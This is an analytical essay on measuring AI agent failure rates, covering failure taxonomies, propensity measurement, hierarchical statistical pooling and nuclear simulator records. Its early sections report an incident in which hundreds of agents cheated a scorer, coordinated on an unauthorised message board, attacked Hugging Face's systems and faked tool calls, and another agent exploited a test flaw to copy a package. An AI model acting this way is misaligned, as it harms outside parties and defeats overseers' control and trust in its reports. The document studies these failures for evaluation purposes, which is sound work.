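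Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

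The agents' perception, planning and coordination largely worked. They noticed traces of one another in a shared system and realized they could communicate. They ran projects over several days, with some agents assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

The agents made ordinary mistakes and sometimes got in each other's way. Their most important mistake was believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, as the published benchmark does. OpenAI's version did not check this, so agents that had already worked out the expected answer by cheating could have submitted it and received full marks.

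This mistake shows a limit of the decisive-error test. Correcting the agents' belief about the scorer might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so that belief is a plausible candidate for the decisive error. But the agents would then have cheated successfully. An evaluator who classified the incident as a failure of understanding would record a real mistake but miss what made the incident worrying.

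The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified weakness, and they discussed this restriction at length. Some also wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond the scope of their task. This reasoning may or may not have guided their actions, but it shows that they had received the information about the limit.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It describes looking for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Under either account, the agents sought a passing score by means their instructions ruled out.

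The fourth pattern is harder to separate from the cognitive functions. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, wrote "GO". Treating that message as authorisation could be a failure of understanding or coordination, or a tendency to go along with other agents.

### Unwanted behaviour that scores as success

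OpenAI found a smaller case during the same investigation. An agent that had to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to access the original, and copied the original into its submission. It considered whether this was allowed, concluded that it only needed to solve the task, and received a high reward.

Each function worked in this case too, and the scorer recorded a success. A failure taxonomy based on failed runs would therefore leave the case out.

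ExploitGym probably contains similar cases. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the specified weakness. But before the incident, OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct answer for only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, the models had got accepted answers to at least 70 tasks in some unintended way.

### Who had the opportunity

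Incident reports rarely include the number of agents that were in a similar position and did nothing wrong, so they usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident database entry with text marked as AI-generated, describes the attack as a malfunction and classifies it by type of harm, industry and severity, but none of these fields gives that number.

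Wijk and colleagues give one such count. Of 533 agents already active on the unauthorised message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. However, these agents had already broken one restriction, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total, but many of the others may never have found the message board. An employer couldn't use either percentage to estimate how often an agent doing ordinary office work would do something similar.

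The 533 agents were not independent, either. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and they read each other's messages. If one agent's announcement persuaded hundreds of others, the evidence is closer to a single trial than to 533. A pooled estimate that treated them as separate trials would have far too narrow a margin of error.

Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of them. The fake calls they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out others. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

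In this incident, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Longer runs on the unsolved tasks may explain part of this ratio, but the ratio still suggests that an impossible task is a powerful context factor.

Follow-up experiments can supply the missing opportunities. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In some cases, the tendency was more than 100 times lower with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT's users get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training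 runs reinforced the behaviour. The METR and Redwood researchers had agreed to leave both questions out of their own investigation.

### Errors and violations

Human reliability analysts commonly distinguish errors from violations. An operator who switches off a cooling pump because he wrongly believes the tank is full has made an error, since he meant to keep the plant safe. An operator who knows the plant needs the pump but switches it off to finish a test on time has committed a violation, even if he expects no harm. A better gauge would help only the first operator, though both may cause the same damage.

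Xing and Chang's list of failure modes has no separate entry for violations. It classes selecting an incorrect goal and deciding to override safety-critical systems as failures of decision-making, and adding steps outside the plan to manipulate safety systems as a failure of action execution. An analyst could file both operators under the same failure mode. Motives appear among the context factors instead, such as reluctance to carry out a plan because of its economic cost.

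An evaluator could follow this precedent and file the Hugging Face attack under decisionmaking, because choosing a goal is a decision. The scheme would keep its five functions, and the evaluator would not have to judge whether a language model intended anything, which is difficult.

But this would mix two rates that can change independently. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, agent A makes 40 bad plans, while agent B makes 10 bad plans and in another 30 runs plans well but exceeds its permissions. Both fail at decision-making 4% of the time. In a job that gives it no reason to exceed its permissions, B would fail about 1% of the time. In a job where it has access to payments and a target it can't meet honestly, it could fail much more than 4% of the time, and better planning might increase the damage.

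The two kinds of failure also differ in how often they can occur and which context factors affect them. An agent has to plan in almost every task, but it can exceed a limit only where there is one and some way around it. The production harness that made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely probably has a much smaller effect on the quality of plans. When pooling evidence, it is therefore better to put propensities in a separate class and also record any function that failed.

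A coder can often assign cases to this class without settling what the agent intended. The evaluator restates the limit plainly and reruns the task. If the agent now respects the limit, it probably misunderstood it the first time. If the agent still crosses it, the evaluator can classify the case as a propensity. Wrong goals that come from misreading a request would still be classified by cognitive function.

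### Measuring propensities

A separate class is useful for prediction only if evaluators can measure what belongs in it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends ADeLe's demand ratings to propensities. It gives each test item an ideal band instead of a single demand level, because a system can have too much or too little of a propensity, while more of an ability never hurts.

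Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, and an overcautious one takes the $10. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this item runs from −3 to 1. The probability of success is:

success probability = A ÷ [(1 + e^(k × (l − p))) × (1 + e^(k × (p − u)))]

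Here p is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and k is the steepness. The researchers increase k for narrow bands and choose A so that the probability is 100% in the middle of the band, and it is about 50% at either limit. With their standard settings, a system at 1 on this scale would choose correctly about 54% of the time, and a system at 2 about 17%. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the usual curve for an ability.

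GPT-4.1 rated the limits for each item using written rubrics. The four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The researchers made the items easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. They then pushed models from six families towards one end or the other of each scale.

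Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and abilities together predicted results better than either did alone, which supports recording both. But the researchers induced the propensities deliberately, and induced propensities may be stronger and more consistent than those a model has by default. The propensities studied, such as a preference for red, are also very different from breaking into another company's servers.

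The idea of a band fits persistence well, because a system can show too little or too much of it. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o showed too little when it made unnecessary requests for confirmation. The agents in ExploitGym showed too much, rarely giving up even when a task appeared impossible. A persistence scale would cover both, whereas a coder using only the five functions might not record the excess persistence.

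Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also separate items that require a neutral system from items on which the propensity makes no difference. An evaluator needs the same distinction to calculate how often an agent persists too long or exceeds a limit. A solvable task with no restrictions gives the agent no occasion to do either, so clean runs on such tasks should not count as opportunities for failure.

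## How much evidence pooling adds, and when it gives false precision

Suppose an evaluator has excluded failures due to harness faults or propensities, identified the function that failed in each remaining run, and counted the opportunities for failure. For one agent, the record covers ten tasks that involve reading figures, with 200 opportunities in each. The agent misread 100 of the 2,000 figures, or 5%. An employer wants to know how often the same agent will misread figures on invoices. In a short trial on invoices, it misread 6 of 50 figures. These numbers are invented for illustration.

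The evaluator can use the two sets of results in three ways. No pooling uses only the invoice trial and gives 12%, although with 50 figures the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Without the trial, this method would give no estimate. Complete pooling treats all 2,050 readings as one task and gives 106 ÷ 2,050, or 5.2%. Partial pooling gives an answer between the two. It estimates how much the ten tasks differ, and the more they differ, the more weight it gives to the invoice trial over the record.

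### What 2,000 pooled opportunities are worth

Before any invoice trial, the best prediction for invoices is the average of the ten tasks. Its approximate variance is:

variance = τ² × (1 + 1/k) + p(1 − p) ÷ (kn)

Here k is the number of tasks in the record, n is the number of opportunities in each, and p is the mean failure rate. The between-task standard deviation, τ, measures how far the tasks' true failure rates typically lie from their mean.

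The last term accounts for chance in the 2,000 readings. The τ²/k term accounts for having sampled only ten of all the tasks that involve reading figures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive these two terms for an agent's average success rate. Predicting a single new task adds another τ², because that task will have its own distance from the mean.

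Testing the agent directly on m invoice figures would give a variance of about p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the number of direct trials that would be as precise as the pooled record. The last column combines the pooled record with the 6 misreadings in 50 invoice figures.

| Between-task standard deviation (τ) | Standard error of the prediction | Equivalent direct trials | Estimate after the invoice trial |
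|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 2,000 | 5.2% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.2 points | About 355 | 5.9% |
| 3 percentage points | 3.2 points | About 47 | 8.6% |

If the tasks differ by 3 points, an evaluator who reports the half-point standard error from complete pooling claims more than six times the precision the data support.

Collecting more data helps only to a limited extent. With τ at 3 points, reading more figures in the same ten tasks could never make the record worth more than 48 direct trials. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise that limit only to 53, which is p(1 − p) ÷ τ². A company with a few hundred old invoices would learn more by testing the agent on them. Pooling is more useful for jobs where trials are expensive or dangerous, or where the company has no examples yet.

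The evaluator also has to estimate τ, and the spread of the observed rates overstates it. With 200 readings per task, chance alone would spread the observed rates by about 1.5 points even if every task had the same true rate. Subtracting the variance due to chance corrects for this, so an observed spread of 3.4 points corresponds to a τ of about 3. But with only ten tasks this estimate is rough, and the true τ could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 points. The record could therefore be worth as many as 100 direct trials or as few as 14.

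Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times, with true success rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure, which accounts for attempts being grouped by task, was 7.3 points, about 2.9 times as large. Further attempts at the same 20 tasks steadily reduced the incorrect figure but hardly changed the correct one.

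### No failures in 2,000 trials

False precision is most tempting when no failures have been observed. If an agent's true failure rate is r, its chance of completing 200 trials without a failure is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 1.5%, so if all 200 trials succeed, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. With 2,000 trials and no failures, that upper bound falls to about 0.15%.

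If the 2,000 trials come from ten tasks, the lower limit applies to a new task only if all the tasks share one failure rate. Suppose instead that the agent never misreads a figure in nine kinds of task out of ten, but misreads 5% of figures in the tenth kind, perhaps because the scans are poor. Ten tasks chosen at random would include none of the bad kind 35% of the time, and the evaluator would then see no failures. The agent's average failure rate would still be 0.5%, over three times the limit. An employer with poor scans would see a failure rate more than 30 times the limit.

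In this situation, the evaluator has ten observations of whether a task is bad, not 2,000. If all ten tasks are clean, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 26% of tasks are bad. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean tasks, and extra trials on the original ten don't help.

### HiBayES and other hierarchical models

Analysts usually do partial pooling with a hierarchical model, which estimates the rate for each group of results together with the spread between groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software package for fitting such models to AI evaluations.

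In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. Complete pooling would give about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide margin of error. This summary is less misleading, but it would still predict performance on a new coding task poorly, and two domains are far too few to estimate how much a third might differ.

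Partial pooling can also produce false precision, as this example shows. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Here the prior favours a spread between domains below about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Near 50%, that is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The actual gap was 37 points, and there were thousands of answers, more than enough to outweigh the prior. With 20 answers per domain, the same prior would probably have made the two estimates nearly equal. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which matters most for the small datasets they built HiBayES to handle.

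Another example from the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary uses GAIA, with four models and ten attempts at each task. Many tasks were solved either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for extra variation in success rates fitted these results better than one that allowed only for chance. This is direct evidence against treating repeated attempts at a few tasks as one large sample.

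Researchers have since used partial pooling for several other purposes:

- *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether a language model helped novices with five laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that cross-validation favoured a hierarchical model of the results.
- *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to check whether an evaluation that stops early leads to the same conclusions as the full run.
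- *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) includes the spread between tasks in its model and gives more attempts to the tasks with the least predictable outcomes.

These studies mostly use pooling to get more information from the tasks they already have. The cross-validation in the biology trial, for example, left out one result at a time rather than a whole task, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict results on a sixth task.

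*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that analysts can skip partial pooling if most groups have at least 20–30 responses. That is too few when failures are rare, because at a 5% failure rate, 30 responses contain an average of only 1.5 failures.

### How much agent tasks differ

An evaluator most needs the value of τ for a single function, such as reading figures. The nearest large estimate is for success on whole tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, programming problems and airline customer service, and estimated how much each source of variation contributed, again in log-odds.

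| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 |
| Harness, differing by task | 1.03 |
| Model, differing by task | 0.88 |
| Harness, the same across all tasks | 0.79 |
| Model, the same across all tasks | 0.78 |

Failure rates vary far more between benchmarks and tasks than between models. A τ of 3 percentage points around a 5% failure rate is about 0.63 in log-odds, roughly a quarter of the spread between benchmarks. If failure rates within a function varied as much as they do between whole benchmarks, and the typical rate were 5%, about two-thirds of benchmarks would have rates between 0.5% and 38%. A pooled record of any size would then provide only as much evidence as two or three direct trials.

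Nine benchmarks are too few to estimate this spread precisely, and Hardy and colleagues give a range of 1.39 to 4.21. Even at 1.39, two-thirds of benchmarks would have rates between about 1% and 17%.

Failure rates for individual functions should vary less than this. Benchmarks differ partly because some tasks have more steps or need more functions, and grouping by function is supposed to remove those differences. Rating each task's demand level, as in ADeLe, should remove more of the variation. The case for pooling depends on how much variation is left. An evaluator could measure this by fitting the same kind of model to steps labelled by function.

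Hardy and colleagues also found a clear benefit from pooling, but for ranking models. They defined reliability as the share of variation in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings are easier to predict because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score without changing their order. An employer who wants a failure rate needs to know how hard the job is, which a ranking doesn't measure.

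### Model version, harness and context

The variance formula also assumes that the agent in the record is the one that will do the new task. Changing the model, the harness or the context can make this false.

Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The leading model will therefore often have lost its lead by the time anyone has labelled its failures in detail.

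A new version improves some tasks more than others and can make some worse, so an evaluator can't adjust all the old rates by the same amount. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking support tasks, average success rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 tasks and rose on 69. Some of these changes were due to chance, but 46 tasks changed by more than the researchers' margin of error, and chance alone would produce only about five such changes.

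An evaluator can still use records from older versions by adding a variance for differences between versions, as is done for differences between tasks. If a function's failure rate typically moves by 2 points from one version to the next, the added variance reduces the record's value in the example with τ at 1 point from about 355 direct trials to about 89.

Harnesses need the same treatment. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, changing the harness probably affected which tasks an agent solved even more than changing the model did. They also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would match under two different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for one about reproducing scientific results. Of the 13 harnesses in their data, 11 appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect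 of a harness from that of its benchmark.

Matching on all these conditions leaves little data. The 29,923 runs cover 287 combinations of benchmark, model and harness, an average of about 104 runs each. Partial pooling lets an evaluator also use runs from similar combinations, but each difference between combinations adds to the variance.

Context is harder to match because evaluators seldom record it. A failure rate from short questions may not apply to long runs, as the distracted agents in *Aegis* suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose ways to measure sensitivity to context. They rerun the same tasks with reworded instructions, faults in the tools or small changes to the environment, such as a different date format. They then divide the new success rate by the original one, so a score near 1 means the changes had little effect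 on the agent's success rate.

This ratio of success rates can be misleading when evaluators pool failures. An agent whose success rate falls from 99% to 97% scores 0.98, which looks excellent, but its failure rate has tripled. An evaluator who wants a weight for the context factor, as in IDHEAS-ECA, should divide the failure rates instead.

### Labelling results as operators produce them

NRC staff faced the same shortage of comparable records, so they built the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA) to collect results from nuclear operators' simulator training. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes an agreement with the company that runs a Texas nuclear plant. The company uses the data to improve its training and shares them with the NRC.

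Instructors divide each simulated emergency into training objectives, such as shutting down a generator before it overheats. They label each objective with its main function and context factors before the crews attempt it. Every crew then performs the same scenario, and the instructors rate the crew's performance on each objective on a four-point scale from excellent to unsatisfactory. For the two lowest ratings, they and the crew also record the type of error, its causes, whether the crew recovered and how the error affected the scenario.

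This arrangement avoids two problems with agent transcripts. Each attempt at an objective counts as one opportunity, so nobody has to decide afterwards how many times a run called for planning. The function label also can't depend on how the attempt turned out.

*Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) reports results for 7,042 attempts. The share rated unsatisfactory ranged from 0.73% for detection to 1.8% for action execution. The paper presents these figures only as illustrations, because nobody had validated the data and training uses a stricter standard than risk analysis. In two of its four examples of an unsatisfactory rating, the crew corrected the error late, but control of the plant was unaffected.

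SACADA also records 201 decisions that crews made under one combination of context factors, none of them unsatisfactory, which limits the average failure rate to about 1.5%. But those decisions came from 16 tasks, with about 13 attempts each, and 13 attempts without a failure only limit a single task's failure rate to about 21%. Chang and colleagues compared these decisions with 115 others, one of them unsatisfactory, in which crews had to rely on their own knowledge instead of a written procedure. If the two conditions were equally difficult, a single failure would fall in the smaller group 36% of the time, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of procedures.

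Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018), in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities*, analysed a larger set of 25,784 attempts. About half had no function label, even though the system was designed to collect one. Among the rest, failure rates ranged from 0.58% to 1.40% across functions, a factor of 2.4. Rates varied much more between contexts within a function. For diagnosis and planning, crews failed 8 of 31 attempts in one context and 7 of 1,590 in another, a factor of nearly 60. These contexts are extremes among 78, but if the true rate were a typical 0.7%, chance would hardly ever produce 8 failures in 31 attempts.

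The 31 attempts came from only two scenarios, so something peculiar to those scenarios may explain the failures. Either way, the function label alone would have given a badly wrong prediction. Counting unfavourable context factors didn't fully solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues found that understanding failed in 0.3% of attempts with no such factors, 0.6% with one and 9% with two, but in only 1.2% with three and in none of the 44 attempts with four or five.

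An AI record could follow SACADA's structure, with some additions:

| SACADA | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Scenario and training objective | Benchmark version, task, starting state and the step under test |
| Main function, chosen before the attempt | The same |
| Context factors, such as workload or conflicting guidance | Context length, irrelevant tools, missing information and limits on permitted actions |
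| Crew | Exact model version, reasoning setting, harness version, and step and token limits |
| Ratings of all attempts | All attempts, including successes |
| Error type and cause | Failure mode, who or what assigned it, and the result of any rerun that tested it |
| Recovery and effect on the scenario | Whether the agent corrected the error and whether the run succeeded |

Labelling steps in advance is harder when testing agents, because they choose how to complete a task. But a benchmark designer can often identify steps that every solution needs, such as finding the total on an invoice, and have the harness log whether the agent got them right.

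Existing formats cover parts of this record. Each row of the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed gives the benchmark, task, model, reasoning setting, harness and whether the run succeeded. That is enough to calculate failure rates for whole tasks, but someone would have to add the functions and context factors. Hardy and colleagues also used the Harbor Index, 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, which keeps both the automatic score and a judge's correction of it. This helps an evaluator separate agent failures from scoring errors.

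The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's framework for running evaluations, and uses each item's score instead of an average. A common log format makes it easier to combine results from different teams, but they would still need to agree on function labels.

SACADA's files show why the parts of a record should share an identifier. One spreadsheet listed every task with its context and totals, and another described only the poor performances. Nelson and colleagues had to match entries across the two by task description, scenario and malfunction, then add a row for every success.

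### Predicting a held-out benchmark

An evaluator can test pooling by function by checking how well failure rates on some benchmarks predict failures on another. The test needs several benchmarks on which the same model and harness have performed steps labelled by function. The evaluator hides one benchmark's results, counts how often its tasks need each function, and predicts its failures from each function's failure rate on the other benchmarks. The evaluator then repeats this for each benchmark.

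Suppose the other benchmarks have failure rates of 2% for detection and 10% for decision-making, with equally many steps of each, so the overall rate is 6%. If 80% of the steps in the held-out benchmark are detection, the function rates give a predicted failure rate of 3.6%. With 1,000 steps, chance would move the observed rate by about 1.2 points either way, so the result could distinguish 3.6% from 6%. If the held-out benchmark had the same mix of functions as the others, both predictions would be 6%, and the result could not show which was better.

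The function groups should be compared with three alternatives:

- **One overall rate** shows whether grouping helps at all.
- **Benchmark groups** use the failure rate of the most similar benchmark, which is roughly what an employer does now when choosing an agent by its score on a related test.
- **Random groups** come from shuffling the function labels among the steps many times. If they predict as well as the real labels, the labels contain no useful information.

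The evaluator should score the margins of error as well as the predictions. If the method gives 90% intervals, about nine in ten held-out failure rates should fall inside them. Complete pooling could predict the average failure rate well and still fail this check badly.

Hardy and colleagues ran a related test on four benchmarks left out of their analysis. Their pooled estimates ordered roughly 89% of model pairs the same way as the held-out results, compared with 73% for a simple average of benchmark scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not clearly larger than chance on any single benchmark. They also predicted rankings, not failure rates, and did not group results by function. The ADeLe predictors do estimate success on new benchmarks, but they use demand ratings instead of failure rates for each function.

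A convincing test would need a fair number of benchmarks, since each one adds only one value of the between-benchmark difference. With nine benchmarks, function groups would have to beat the overall rate on at least eight to make luck an unlikely explanation, because seven or more wins would happen about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good.
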